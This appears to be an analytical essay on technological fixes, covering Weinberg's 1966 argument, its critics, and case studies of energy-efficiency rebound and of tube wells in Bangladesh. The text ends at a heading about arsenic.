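# What the Record of Technological Fixes Predicts for AI Aimed at Societal Problems

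## Technological fixes: the idea, its terms and the choice of cases

A technological fix is a technical remedy for a social or environmental problem that requires little change in people's behaviour, norms or institutions. A standard example is the safer car, which protects careless and drunk drivers without changing their behaviour. The alternative is a social measure, which works through law, prices, persuasion, education or organisation. The physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the phrase "technological fix" in 1965, while directing Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the US government's nuclear research centre in Tennessee. Engineers, historians and philosophers have debated the idea since, and the debate now includes artificial intelligence (AI), which its promoters offer as a remedy for problems as different as weak schooling and climate change.

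The idea of a technological fix is older than the phrase. *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) traces it to Howard Scott, the leader of an American movement between the world wars that wanted engineers to take over from politicians. Scott liked to tell a story about streetcar passengers who rode on the outside platforms, fell off and hurt themselves. Laws, policing and public education didn't stop them, so engineers built cars without platforms. In 1956 Richard Meier, a chemist who had turned to urban planning, argued more generally that one can often restate a social problem as a scientific or engineering problem and then solve it. Weinberg read Meier with approval, but only after working out his own version.

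### Weinberg's argument

Weinberg tried out the argument in two speeches in the spring of 1966 and then published it as widely as he could. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, counts seven periodicals that printed it over the following year. The argument in the best-known printing, Weinberg's *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), is roughly as follows.

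A social problem exists because many people individually behave in ways that society finds unacceptable. To solve it, someone must persuade or force many of them to behave differently, for example by having fewer babies, driving more carefully or giving up a racial prejudice. This is slow and often fails, because people must forgo an immediate gain for a distant, collective one. Solving a technical problem takes far fewer decisions. Weinberg wrote that once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, mobilising the Manhattan Project was relatively simple. Engineers can also judge fairly easily whether a device is feasible, and they can tell when it works, whereas nobody quite knows when a city counts as renewed or its air as clean enough. It therefore makes sense to turn social problems into technical ones wherever possible. A successful fix would either remove the problem without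 any change in attitudes or alter it enough to make a solution feasible.

The Manhattan Project may suit this argument too well, because it had a single customer, which paid for the device and decided how to use it. Most remedies for social problems work only if many people accept, buy, maintain or vote money for them, and these are the kind of individual decisions that Weinberg hoped to avoid. The number of decisions needed to invent something is a poor guide to the number needed to put it to use. Weinberg partly recognized this, since he listed among his opponents' complaints that a fix needs "a positive social action" to take effect, and he granted that they were right.

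Weinberg also remarked that a "crisp and beautiful" technical solution helps people to see the problem it solves, and doubted that Americans would have worried so much about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not been ready to relieve it. This effect is useful when the problem is real and neglected, but it might also lead the director of a reactor laboratory, as Weinberg was, to think the world needs reactors. He was open about this interest. He said that the government's great laboratories were oriented toward technology rather than social questions, and he wanted the government to set them to work on social problems.

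He conceded more than his reputation suggests. He wrote that technological solutions to social problems tend to be "incomplete and metastable, to replace one ...". A metastable arrangement holds only until something disturbs it, and his example was the peace he credited to the hydrogen bomb. He then proposed more technology to steady that peace, including civil defence and desalination plants. Technology would "never replace social engineering", his term for social measures, but it could widen reformers' choices and, above all, "buy time".

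A technological fix can give people time to work on a problem's causes, but that time helps only if they use it. A fix that controls a problem for twenty years while legislators and teachers work on the causes is a good choice, but it may be a bad one if its success persuades them that there is nothing left to do.

### His examples and how they fared

Weinberg's two past examples were mass production, which he said had eased poverty without a Marxist redistribution of wealth, and the hydrogen bomb, which he said had given rulers a reason to avoid large wars without making them better men. The future fixes he emphasized most were the intrauterine device (IUD), a contraceptive that a doctor inserts once, and nuclear reactors that would turn seawater into fresh water. He also briefly mentioned safer cars, an idea he took from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader; cheap computers that would improve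 elementary teaching without first improving the teachers; and, among the "really fanciful" fixes, air conditioners with free electricity for Black families in Watts. His forecast about computers can now be tested against decades of classroom experience.

Weinberg had started with Watts, a district of Los Angeles where six days of rioting broke out in August 1965 after police treated a Black motorist harshly. Two days after the riots ended, he wrote to a White House science adviser to suggest air conditioning for slum dwellings. Soon afterwards he told the head of the official inquiry that it would cost an estimated $40 million for some 150,000 homes. Johnston reports from the letters that Weinberg's evidence was a correlation between hot weather and riots in India. Weinberg called the approach "superficial and possibly heartless", though he thought it might just work. No written replies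 survive. Many residents would have welcomed an air conditioner, but a correlation with the weather is weak evidence that heat mattered as much as poverty and policing in causing the riots.

Safer cars are the best example on the list. Wunsch (2021), in *Book Review*, puts American motor deaths per mile driven at 7 percent of the 1923 rate, and credits safety glass, seat belts, airbags and better highways. He adds that legislators had to make seat belts and airbags compulsory, set speed limits and require inspections, and that the public needed some persuading. The engineering worked alongside the social measures it was supposed to make unnecessary.

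The hydrogen bomb is harder to judge, because nobody can know how the Cold War would have gone without it, and deterrence that has held so far could still fail. Weinberg felt vindicated when the Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange, and *Technological Remedies for Social Problems* (Sætra and Selinger, 2024) notes that the case for nuclear deterrence is still fairly mainstream among scholars of international relations.

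Desalination spread, as Weinberg expected, but mostly without the nuclear reactors he thought would power it. He had "little doubt" that huge plants producing both power and water would line many dry coasts within ten to twenty years. American officials shared this hope, and *A Cautionary Tale of Water and Power* (Davis, 2015) describes preliminary designs for paired reactors, one of which was to yield a billion gallons of fresh water a day. None of these giant plants was built. A smaller project at Bolsa Island in California, meant to produce 150 million gallons a day, was cancelled because of high costs and the withdrawal of Southern California Edison (*Bolsa project halted by high costs, SCE withdrawal forces cancellation*, 1968). Even so, by 2016 almost 19,000 desalination plants could produce 88.6 million cubic metres a day, according to *Desalination*, a survey by the World Nuclear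 Association, an industry body. Most of them ran on fossil fuels, and most used reverse osmosis, in which pumps force salt water through a membrane. Japan's reactor-linked plants yielded about 14,000 cubic metres a day. Desalinated water also remained more expensive than Weinberg expected. His eventual target for farm water was under ten cents per thousand gallons, or about 16 cents per cubic metre in 2006 money, but a 2006 study by the International Atomic Energy Agency put the cost of reverse osmosis at 50 to 94 cents per cubic metre.

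The IUD fell short of expectations in India, the country Weinberg had most in mind. He reasoned that a woman on the pill must stay motivated every day, whereas a woman who accepts an IUD has to decide only once, and he cited early experience in India. Time's *India the Loop Way* gave the Indian government's target for the Lippes loop, a cheap early IUD, as a million within a year, rising to five million a year. Press' *Contraceptive for Indian Women* (1965) reported the larger aim of cutting the birth rate from 40 to 25 per thousand within ten years, with sterilisation and other methods also contributing. Half a century later, female sterilisation made up 75.5 percent of modern contraceptive use in India, according to survey figures in SPRF's *Gender and Family Planning* (2021). The IUD had improved by then. *Barriers and Acceptance of Intrauterine Contraceptive Devices (IUCD) Among Married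 Women* (Mukherjee and Swain, 2023) describes the modern copper version as safe and highly effective, but little used in India.

In Taiwan, by contrast, the IUD was the leading method of the family planning campaign from 1964 to 1976, with a share of 64 percent, according to *The making of the 'useless and pathological' uterus in Taiwan*, a history of the period. An early trial had found that women accepted the loop readily, the American-led campaign promoted it heavily, and public clinics fitted it free. The IUD's success therefore depended heavily on the programme around it and on what women thought of it, as well as on the device itself. Weinberg was not alone in looking at the IUD from the planner's side. Takeshita, a historian of the device, quotes the contraceptive researcher Christopher Tietze, who said it attracted "the doers" because it was "something that you could do to the people".

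### How the term became an insult

Criticism came early, some of it from allies. In 1969 Meier, whose work Weinberg admired, attacked the plan for nuclear complexes that would combine power, desalinated water, fertiliser and farming. Meier argued that similar earlier projects had been "dismal failures" because their planners had neglected "people problems" such as settlement, law, custom, marketing and management. The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess objected that technical solutions look reasonable only because somebody has first framed the problem narrowly. In 1975 the sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer accepted that polio vaccine and safer cars made obvious sense because they served values people already shared, but thought poverty was a different matter. They also complained that Weinberg mostly dealt with problems that earlier fixes had caused. The historian Thomas Hughes later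 concluded from a set of case studies that "most technological fixes leave us in a fix."

In an exchange with Burns and Studer that Johnston quotes, Weinberg answered that social measures also have unforeseen side effects, and that they have gone wrong more often than technical ones because they go to the heart of the matter. He offered no count, but he was right to compare technical fixes with the alternatives. A fix may have serious faults and still work better than the law or campaign a government would otherwise have tried, or than doing nothing.

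Whether or not the critics were right, their usage prevailed, and "techno-fix" came to mean a cheap, quick and inappropriate use of technology. In 2013 the writer Evgeny Morozov popularized a related term, "solutionism", in his book *To Save Everything, Click Here*. The word had been in occasional use since the 1950s, and Morozov used it as an "unabashedly pejorative term" for grand and narrow-minded answers to complex, contested problems. Weinberg had written about governments and their laboratories, whereas Morozov was criticizing Silicon Valley. He argued that its entrepreneurs see in social life only the faults that software can remove, such as inefficiency and ambiguity, and sometimes invent the problem in order to sell the remedy.

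When "techno-fix" is used as an insult, it presumes failure, which should be judged on evidence. The philosophers Sætra and Selinger therefore define it neutrally, as a technological remedy for a social problem that involves only "minimal use of political power or economic incentives" to change individual behaviour and requires no change in social norms. Their examples include carbon capture, electric cars, robots in elder care and the use of diabetes drugs against obesity. They reserve "techno-solutionism" for projects that aim to change norms and remake society. By these definitions, an AI tutor added to an existing classroom is a fix, while a plan to replace a country's institutions with computer systems is solutionism. They also point out, against the harsher critics, that past failures can make the next failure more or less probable but cannot show that every fix must fail.

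The word "minimal" is a weakness in the neutral definition. Seat belts save lives largely because laws make people wear them, so a strict reader might not count the safer car, Weinberg's best case, as a technological fix. It seems better to apply the definition to what a remedy's promoters propose, and then to see how much social change the remedy needed. Johnston (2020) finds in *The Future for Fixing* that people and institutions have repeatedly had to adapt to support fixes that promoters had presented as purely technical.

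### Three rules for telling good candidates from bad

If some fixes work and others do not, it would help to know in advance which is which. In December 2008 Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar at Arizona State University, and Richard Nelson, an economist at Columbia, proposed three rules in the journal *Nature*. As Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* gives them, they are:

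1. The technology must largely embody the cause-effect relationship that connects the problem to the solution.
2. People must be able to assess the effects of the fix by relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research and development is most likely to contribute decisively when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Sarewitz and Nelson explained the rules by comparing vaccines with the teaching of reading. A vaccine addresses almost all the variables that matter for preventing the disease, so it works reliably even in what they called "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system". Because its benefit is hard to dispute, doctors, parents, school districts, insurers, manufacturers and regulators can coordinate despite their different interests. Opponents have attacked vaccines on moral and practical grounds from the beginning but have not stopped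 their advance. The vaccine, which came out of trial and folk wisdom more than two centuries ago, also gives researchers a fixed object to improve.

The teaching of reading has no such object. Schools have tried many methods and technologies, but none has won lasting or widespread acceptance, and Sarewitz and Nelson saw no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective over a century. Research on reading reaches children only through teacher training, incentives, school organisation and public policy, and something can go wrong at each stage. Sarewitz and Nelson advised that governments may still pay for research on a problem that fails the three rules, but should describe it as a long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure.

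The rules are rough. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016), economists who set out to formalize them, call the original version a broad heuristic with advantages and disadvantages. The rules still sort some of Weinberg's examples sensibly. The mechanism that removes salt is in the desalination membrane itself, and anyone can measure the salt that remains, whereas no one had established that air conditioners in Watts would prevent riots. How well the rules sort harder cases has to be tested against the evidence.

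All three concern only whether a fix will do its intended job. They leave out its side effects and whom those would affect, so a fix could pass all three and still ruin a river.

### Side effects and the eight cases

Four terms cover most of what can go wrong with a fix that works. Rebound is the share of an expected saving that disappears because people do more of an activity once it becomes cheaper or safer. Displaced harm is harm that a fix moves to other people, another place or a later time, or turns into another kind of damage. Weinberg recognized this problem in the aqueduct, the traditional answer to water shortage, which he described as a way of stealing water from someone too poor or too weak to prevent the theft. A replacement hazard is a new danger from the substitute for a banned or harmful substance. Resistance is the loss of a fix's effect because its target, such as an insect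 or a parasite, evolves.

The fifth, deterred action, is the other measures that people do not take because they expect the fix to make them unnecessary. It is the hardest to observe, since the evidence would be laws that nobody passed and habits that nobody changed. Deterred action is the central issue in the dispute over geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. Johnston faults such schemes for undermining efforts to cut greenhouse gases at the source. Wunsch replies that this is a false choice, and points to the writer Stewart Brand, who favours geoengineering research and has compared a failure to cut emissions to Russian roulette with five loaded chambers. Brand's position shows that advocates can want both, but not whether governments and voters will still want both once a cheaper remedy seems available.

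Weinberg's own list would be a poor test of his idea, because much of it consists of forecasts or claims that nobody can check, such as the one about the hydrogen bomb. A better test needs cases in which researchers have measured what happened, including the drawbacks and who they affected. It also needs a range of outcomes, because choosing only failures or only successes would bias the result. Five historical cases meet both conditions: energy efficiency, the tube wells of Bangladesh, the chemicals in refrigerators, the high-yielding crops of the Green Revolution, and the campaigns to eradicate malaria and smallpox. In three more cases, the remedy is a computer or an AI system: tutoring software in schools, automated checks on welfare claims, and AI as an answer to climate change.

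The eight cases can show how a fix works or fails, step by step, and whether the same steps recur when the remedy is software. They were picked for their evidence and variety, so they cannot be used to estimate how often fixes succeed in general. The well-documented cases may well be unusual, because researchers study triumphs and scandals more than devices that did a little good and went out of use.

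## Energy efficiency and the rebound in energy use

Energy efficiency is a straightforward technological fix, since a better engine or lamp does the same work with less energy. For a single machine, it satisfies Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules: the saving comes from the machine itself, anyone with a meter can check it, and engineers have a standard design to improve. But the social goal is usually to use less energy in total, and energy per kilometre or per hour of light is only a proxy for that goal. Because of rebound, the proxy can improve while total energy use stays the same or rises.

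### Jevons and the steam engine

The English economist William Stanley Jevons made this argument in 1865 in *The Coal Question*. He feared that Britain would run short of cheap coal, and he was replying to people who expected more efficient engines and furnaces to solve the problem. He wrote that it was "wholly a confusion of ideas" to suppose that using fuel economically meant consuming less of it.

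Jevons thought that if a blast furnace needs less coal per ton of iron, profits rise and attract new capital, the price of iron falls, and customers buy more of it. Eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saves. Even where this does not happen within one trade, cheaper iron stimulates other trades that burn coal. He made an exception for household fires, which used about a third of British coal, and expected most of the coal saved there to stay in the ground.

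Jevons's main evidence was the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early version wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run, so "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". In less than a hundred years, engineers increased the weight of water an engine could lift one foot on a bushel of coal from 5.6 million pounds to 80 million, and steam spread from draining mines to driving factories. Jevons expected further gains to bring in steam ploughs and displace sailing ships, since steam was already close to being economical for both uses. The strongest part of his case is that efficiency can create uses that nobody would have paid for before, as well as encouraging existing ones.

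Jevons's figures for Scottish iron are less conclusive. Ironmakers there cut the coal they used per ton of iron to less than a third, and the trade's total coal consumption rose tenfold, so output must have grown more than thirtyfold. Fuel economy could explain all of that growth only if cutting one of the costs of iron by two thirds had multiplied sales by thirty. Railways and exports were growing at the same time, so the trade would presumably have burned some of the extra coal anyway. In 1936, John Maynard Keynes called Jevons's argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated" (quoted in *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question*, 2014).

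### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

Economists now classify the effect Jevons described by where the extra energy use occurs. Direct rebound is extra use of the improved product. The owner of a more efficient car pays less per kilometre and drives more, partly because driving is now cheaper relative to other things and partly because the owner has more money to spend overall. A firm with a more efficient furnace may use it in place of labour or materials, and may sell more because its product is cheaper.

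Indirect rebound comes from spending the money left over on other things that take energy. The car's owner might buy a flight, which takes a lot of energy, or books, which take little.

Economy-wide rebound includes these two effects plus changes that spread through markets. When many drivers buy less petrol, its price falls and other people buy more. Goods that take a lot of energy to make become relatively cheap and gain a larger share of the economy, while higher productivity encourages investment and growth. In *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) also list an effect that can reduce rebound, in which low energy prices discourage investment in energy supply and later rise again as a result.

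In each case the measure is the same:

R = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving)

If a car that covers 10,000 km a year improves from 8 to 6 litres per 100 km, its annual fuel use should fall from 800 litres to 600, an expected saving of 200. If the owner now drives 11,000 km, the car burns 660 litres and the actual saving is 140. Rebound, the share of the expected saving that is lost, is 1 − 140/200, or 30 percent. If the owner also spends the money saved on things that take the energy of another 20 litres to produce, the saving falls to 120 litres and rebound rises to 40 percent. Ignoring that spending, the car burns more than the original 800 litres if the owner drives more than 13,333 km, which is called backfire. At 14,000 km it burns 840 litres, and rebound is 120 percent. The same arithmetic applies to farmland when crop yields rise, and to the electricity that AI uses when its chips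 and models become more efficient.

### Evidence from homes and cars

Most studies of direct rebound estimate it from how people respond to fuel prices, rather than from observed efficiency improvements. They assume that drivers respond to a change in the cost per kilometre in the same way whether fuel prices or efficiency caused it. The usual measure is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in use for each one percent change in price. If a 10 percent fall in the price of fuel leads people to drive 2 percent more, the elasticity is −0.2, and a small gain in efficiency should produce a direct rebound of about 20 percent.

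Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, selected the estimates they considered most reliable, mainly for driving and household electricity in the United States. Those estimates suggest direct rebound of 5 to 40 percent, with most between 5 and 25 percent. A German study of driving found rebound of 46 percent, perhaps because Germany has more expensive petrol and better public transport. When consumers spend their savings on other goods, this adds roughly 5 to 15 percentage points, and Gillingham and his co-authors put the usual total for consumers at 20 to 40 percent.

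These estimates are good evidence that consumers in rich countries keep most of the expected saving for at least a few years. They are weaker evidence about longer periods, because over decades people can move house or change jobs, and few studies measure such responses credibly. Estimates also go out of date. The price elasticity of American petrol use was between −0.21 and −0.34 in the late 1970s, but between −0.03 and −0.08 in 2001–2006. Studies of poorer countries mostly give similar numbers, but their data are poor. For heating and other household uses, the evidence is old, and Steve Sorrell's 2007 review found wide ranges.

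Real programmes can do much worse than the elasticities suggest. In Mexico, the government subsidised households to replace old refrigerators and air conditioners. Households that got a new refrigerator used only 7 percent less electricity, and those that got a new air conditioner used more, which the formula counts as backfire. Gillingham and colleagues do not attribute this to efficiency alone, because the new models may have been larger or quieter and the households also received money. That distinction matters for estimating rebound, but it matters less to a government that paid for the programme to save electricity.

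### Why the economy-wide figures are larger and less certain

Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of rebound across whole economies. Twenty-one used computable general equilibrium models, which are sets of equations for an economy's producers, consumers and trade. The modeller raises energy productivity in some sectors, often by 5 or 10 percent, lets all prices adjust, and compares the result with a run without the improvement. Rebound in these studies averaged 58 percent, with a median of 55 percent. The other twelve studies averaged 71 percent. Among these, the average was 104 percent for statistical analyses of historical data, 62 percent for other macroeconomic models, and 46 percent for growth accounting, which credits part of economic growth to technical change and calculates the energy that this growth required. Brockway and colleagues conclude that rebound may erode more than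 half of the expected energy savings.

These figures are higher than those for homes and cars partly because they also include the fall in energy prices, the growth of output and, in most of the studies, industry, where efficiency can raise exports and investment.

Estimates of rebound across a whole economy are less certain because nobody can observe the same economy without the improvement. Modellers have to assume how easily firms can use energy in place of labour and capital, and the values they choose have little empirical basis. Assumptions about labour supply also affect the results. In one model of the United Kingdom, rebound for electricity was 21 percent if the supply of labour did not respond to wages and 47 percent if it did. Similar models gave about 30 percent for the United Kingdom but more than 100 percent for Scotland, largely because Scotland sells so much electricity to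 England and Wales. A statistical study of 40 countries and regions produced estimates from −2,716 percent for Brazil to 636 percent for Indonesia. Most studies also ignore the cost of improving efficiency, although money spent on insulation or a new motor can't be spent on something else.

Brockway and his co-authors are impressed that such different methods give broadly similar results. The agreement is some evidence for those results, but the 21 models are all based on the same family of production functions, so they are far from 21 independent measurements.

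### Three centuries of cheaper light

Lighting allows a test over a longer period, because Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, reconstructed the price and use of artificial light in Britain since 1711. They collected records of candles, gas, kerosene and electricity, and converted them into lumen-hours using the efficiency of each period's lamps. A lumen is a unit of light. A wax candle gives about 13 lumens, and a 60-watt filament bulb gives about 700.

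| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours (£, 2000 prices) | Income per person (£, 2000 prices) | Light used per person (thousand lumen-hours a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 8,000 | 1,750 | 1.1 |
| 1850 | 2,600 | 1,500 | 13 |
| 1900 | 250 | 3,200 | 255 |
| 1950 | 18 | 5,400 | 3,100 |
| 2000 | 2.5 | 17,000 | 13,000 |

In 1800 the average person used as much light in a year as one wax candle gives in 85 hours. By 2000 the average person used as much as two 60-watt bulbs give when left on day and night, counting light in offices and streets as well as homes. Spending per person, calculated as price times use, was about £9 a year in 1800, £64 in 1900 and £33 in 2000. People therefore spent more on light over the nineteenth century even though it became far cheaper.

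People used more light partly because they had become richer. Fouquet and Pearson separated the effects of income and price by estimating how lighting use responded to each over successive fifty-year periods. The price elasticity was about −1.2 until the 1840s, reached −1.7 in the 1860s, and then weakened to between about −0.5 and −0.7 for most of the twentieth century. An elasticity stronger than −1 implies backfire. In the 1860s, a 10 percent gain in efficiency would have led people to use about 17 percent more light, and therefore more fuel. For most of the twentieth century, rebound was still large, at about 50 to 70 percent, but efficiency gains saved energy on balance, other things being equal.

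Fouquet and Pearson suggest that gas and kerosene lamps first made light good and cheap enough for people to work, study and meet at night, so they wanted much more of it. A century later these activities were ordinary and the demand was closer to satisfied. The exact elasticities are uncertain because the early data are thin, and Fouquet and Pearson left out some of the income results for 1850 to 1870 because they made so little sense. But a cruder check supports the pattern. If use had moved in proportion to income and inversely to price, light per person would have grown less than 60-fold in the nineteenth century and 500-fold in the twentieth. It grew about 220-fold and then 50-fold.

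### LEDs and the night sky

Light-emitting diodes (LEDs) brought the latest fall in the cost of light. In 2010 Jeffrey Tsao and colleagues extrapolated from the past to forecast that by 2030 the world might use ten times as much light and twice as much energy to produce it. Fouquet and Pearson's later elasticities suggest a different result for rich countries. If new lamps are five times as efficient as the old ones, roughly the gain from a filament bulb to a compact fluorescent, and income doesn't change, then with an elasticity of −0.6 people would use about 2.6 times as much light and about half as much electricity. With the elasticity of the 1860s, they would use about 15 times as much light and three times as much electricity. Poor households may be closer to the second case. One estimate for rural India in the 1990s put rebound in lighting at 50 to 200 percent, while a review of household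 lighting put it at 5 to 20 percent.

The evidence on how much light LEDs give off is better than the evidence on how much electricity they use. *Environmental risks from artificial nighttime lighting widespread and increasing across Europe* reports that emissions in the green part of the spectrum were 11.1 percent higher in 2014–2020 than in 2012–2013, and infers that energy use probably rose as well. That inference is doubtful because, if a new lamp needs half the power for the same light, electricity use rises only if people more than double the amount of light. The extra light may not be rebound either, since the paper mentions a European standard that led to brighter street lighting. Establishing what happened to electricity use would require meter readings from before and after the switch to LEDs.

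Extra light can do harm even if it takes less electricity to produce. In *Citizen scientists report global rapid reductions in the visibility of stars*, Kyba, Altıntaş and colleagues (2023) analysed 51,351 observations from 2011 to 2022, in which volunteers chose which of eight star maps best matched their night sky. The loss of visible stars was equivalent to the sky growing 9.6 percent brighter each year (6.5 percent in Europe and 10.4 percent in North America). At the global rate, a child born where 250 stars are visible would see 100 by the age of 18. Artificial skyglow also affects plants and animals, and laboratory studies have found changes in the physiology of fish. If efficient lighting is responsible, this is a displaced harm, which falls on astronomers, wildlife and people who never chose the lamps.

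It remains unclear whether LEDs are responsible. Their share of new general lighting worldwide rose from under 1 percent in 2011 to 47 percent in 2019, so the timing fits, but Kyba and colleagues write only that stars are disappearing "despite (or perhaps due to)" LEDs. At the volunteers' North American locations, satellites recorded a slight decline in light over much of the same period. The volunteers could still be right, because the satellite sensor misses much of the blue light from white LEDs and detects little of the light that windows and signs emit sideways. The effect also depends on how LEDs are installed. In one Chinese region, according to *Nighttime light dynamics reveal peri-urban brightening and population decoupling*, many of the brightest districts darkened in satellite images after a surge of LED retrofits, while villages and logistics yards on the outskirts grew much brighter.

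### Is backfire common or rare?

People who think backfire is common can point to history. Energy efficiency and energy use have both increased enormously since Jevons wrote. Economic growth in developing countries has been as energy-intensive as earlier growth in industrialised ones, despite much better technology. Two of the studies that Brockway and colleagues reviewed put rebound in the United States since the 1960s and 1970s at about 100 percent, the point at which improving efficiency saves no energy.

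In *The rebound effect is overplayed*, published in *Nature*, Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2013) dispute how critics of efficiency programmes were using the idea of rebound. In a longer 2015 paper, Gillingham and colleagues argue that history shows only a correlation between efficiency and energy use, since energy use might have grown even faster without the gains in efficiency. They also show that a fall in the price of energy can't cause backfire by itself, because the price falls only if total demand has fallen. Ignoring signs, this part of rebound is roughly the demand elasticity divided by the sum of the demand and supply elasticities. For oil, with a demand elasticity of 0.4 and a supply elasticity of 1.0, it is about 30 percent.

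Backfire across an economy therefore requires faster growth or a large shift towards energy-intensive production. Gillingham and his co-authors doubt that the shift is large, since energy is mostly used alongside other inputs instead of replacing them. Extra diesel, for example, is of little use without a lorry and a driver. They add that some theoretical models produce backfire only because of an assumption their designers chose, and that the opposite assumption would produce no rebound. They expect total rebound to seldom exceed 60 percent, but call this judgement subjective.

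The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. One puts the rebound at usually no more than 60 percent, and the other reports averages of 58 and 71 percent. Both views imply that efficiency normally saves energy, but much less than engineers predict. They disagree mainly about the growth effect, to which Gillingham and his co-authors attribute only 5 of their 60 percentage points, while admitting that it has the least evidence of all the effects.

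Fouquet and Pearson, following Robert Ayres and colleagues, distinguish radical inventions, which open new uses and cause large rebounds, from small improvements to familiar products, which cause small ones. This helps explain how Jevons's argument could hold for steam engines but not for refrigerators. The history of lighting supports the distinction, since efficiency gains led to backfire while light was scarce and to partial rebound once it was plentiful. Backfire is probably rare for household appliances in rich countries, but quite plausible for a new general-purpose technology or among people who still lack much of what energy provides.

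Better data could settle some of this. Researchers could give randomly chosen households appliances that differ from their old ones only in efficiency, then meter all their energy use and track their spending for several years, in poor countries as well as rich ones. For industry, they would need similar comparisons between plants, and evidence on whether efficiency in one sector leads to inventions in others. The ideal experiment for whole economies would compare two identical worlds, one with the improvement and one without. Because that is impossible, the answer will probably always depend partly on a model, though better measurements of how easily firms can substitute energy for labour and capital would narrow the range of estimates.

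### How a price or a cap limits rebound

A government can limit rebound without knowing its exact size, for example by taxing fuel enough to offset the savings from efficiency. In the car example, the fuel for each kilometre becomes a quarter cheaper. If a tax raises the price of petrol by a third, a kilometre costs what it did before, and the owner has no new reason to drive more. At 10,000 km the owner also spends as much on fuel as before, so there is no extra money for flights. However, the government has new revenue, and spending it or returning it to taxpayers will cause some indirect rebound. The International Energy Agency used a partial version of this method in a 2019 scenario. It assumed higher transport fuel duty, so that falling demand for oil would not make fuel cheaper for drivers, but it mentioned no similar adjustment for other fuels.

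Brockway and Sorrell (2021) list carbon taxes and higher efficiency targets among the possible responses to rebound. If rebound is 50 percent, a government has to plan for twice the saving it wants. As rebound approaches 100 percent, no target is high enough to achieve that saving.

A cap on fuel use controls the total directly. Suppose a government sells permits for a fixed quantity of fuel and enforces the limit. When cars become more efficient, drivers need fewer permits, the price of permits falls, and other users buy the spare ones. Rebound still occurs, but only within the limit. As long as the cap binds, efficiency doesn't reduce fuel use any further, but it makes the cap cheaper to meet, which may persuade the government to tighten it.

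Both instruments work only where they apply. If one country burns less oil, the world price falls and other countries may burn more. The choice of what to limit also matters. In one of the models in Brockway's review, rebound for efficiency gains in Swedish homes was about 40 percent for energy but over 100 percent for carbon emissions, because Swedish electricity is so low in carbon that saving it avoids few emissions. A limit on carbon would address that problem directly, while allowing people to use as much clean energy as they liked.

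Gillingham and colleagues object to policies that aim to suppress rebound for its own sake. Extra driving, warmth or light is worth something to the person who chose it, so they count rebound as a benefit unless it causes serious harm to others. *Reconsidering the Rebound Effect*, by Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, calls LEDs a step in the right direction against both global warming and global poverty. The objection is sound, particularly for a family that could not previously afford to light its home, and it favours pricing energy to reflect the damage it does rather than to cancel every gain in efficiency.

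A carbon tax or a cap on energy use would not do much to reduce light pollution, because an efficient lamp on clean electricity can still shine all night at little cost. Reducing light pollution requires limits on the light itself. Kyba and colleagues write that effective ways of doing so are well understood, and that many of them also save electricity, but so far only some localities have adopted them.

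## Tube wells and arsenic in Bangladesh

A tube well is a pipe sunk into the ground, usually 10 to 200 metres deep, with a hand pump on top. From the 1970s, the government of Bangladesh and aid agencies promoted tube wells so that people could stop drinking from ponds and rivers, which carried cholera and dysentery. The well water was almost free of germs, but in many places it contained arsenic.

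At Matlab, a rural area where researchers have recorded births and deaths since 1966, diarrhoea caused 26 percent of all deaths in 1966–77 and 47 percent of deaths among children aged one to four (Caldwell, Caldwell and colleagues, 2002, *Tubewells and arsenic in Bangladesh*). Attempts to purify ponds, immunise people against waterborne disease and develop safe latrines had all been frustrating. Wells avoided these difficulties because they reached clean water beneath the dirty water, and people only had to walk to a different place, often a nearer one, to use them.

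UNICEF and the World Bank helped to pay for the early wells, but households soon began buying their own. By 2000, 86 percent of wells were private. The median cost was about $38, roughly a tenth of annual income per person. In a survey by Caldwell and his colleagues, half the respondents wanted a well mainly for safe water, and the other half for convenience or to stop depending on neighbours. Weinberg had hoped to avoid the need for many individual decisions, but millions of households readily chose to get a well because having one in the yard saved the women hours of carrying water. By the early 1990s, 95 percent of rural Bangladeshis used tube wells. *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water* (Buchmann, Field and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of shallow wells built from the 1970s to the 1990s at 8.6 million.

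### How much the wells reduced child deaths

According to *Increase in Diarrheal Disease Associated with Arsenic Mitigation in Bangladesh* (Wu, van Geen and colleagues, 2011), infant mortality fell from 140 per 1,000 births in the 1970s to 65, and infant deaths from diarrhoea fell from as many as 36 per 1,000 to 13. The fall in diarrhoea deaths therefore accounts for at most 23 of the 75 deaths avoided per 1,000 births, just under a third. The wells could not have contributed more than that unless clean water also prevented deaths from other causes.

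Their actual share was probably smaller. Over the same period, health workers distributed oral rehydration salts, which replace fluid lost to diarrhoea, and vaccination, antibiotics and nutrition improved. Early studies at Matlab found little or no difference in cholera and other diarrhoea between people who drank well water and those who did not, perhaps because both groups still bathed and washed dishes in ponds. Later evidence is more favourable. *Diarrheal disease risk in rural Bangladesh decreases as tubewell density increases* links a higher density of wells around Matlab in 2002–2004 to fewer reported cases of cholera and of shigellosis, a bacterial dysentery. The wells probably saved many children, but nobody has a reliable count.

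### How arsenic got into the water, and why nobody tested for it

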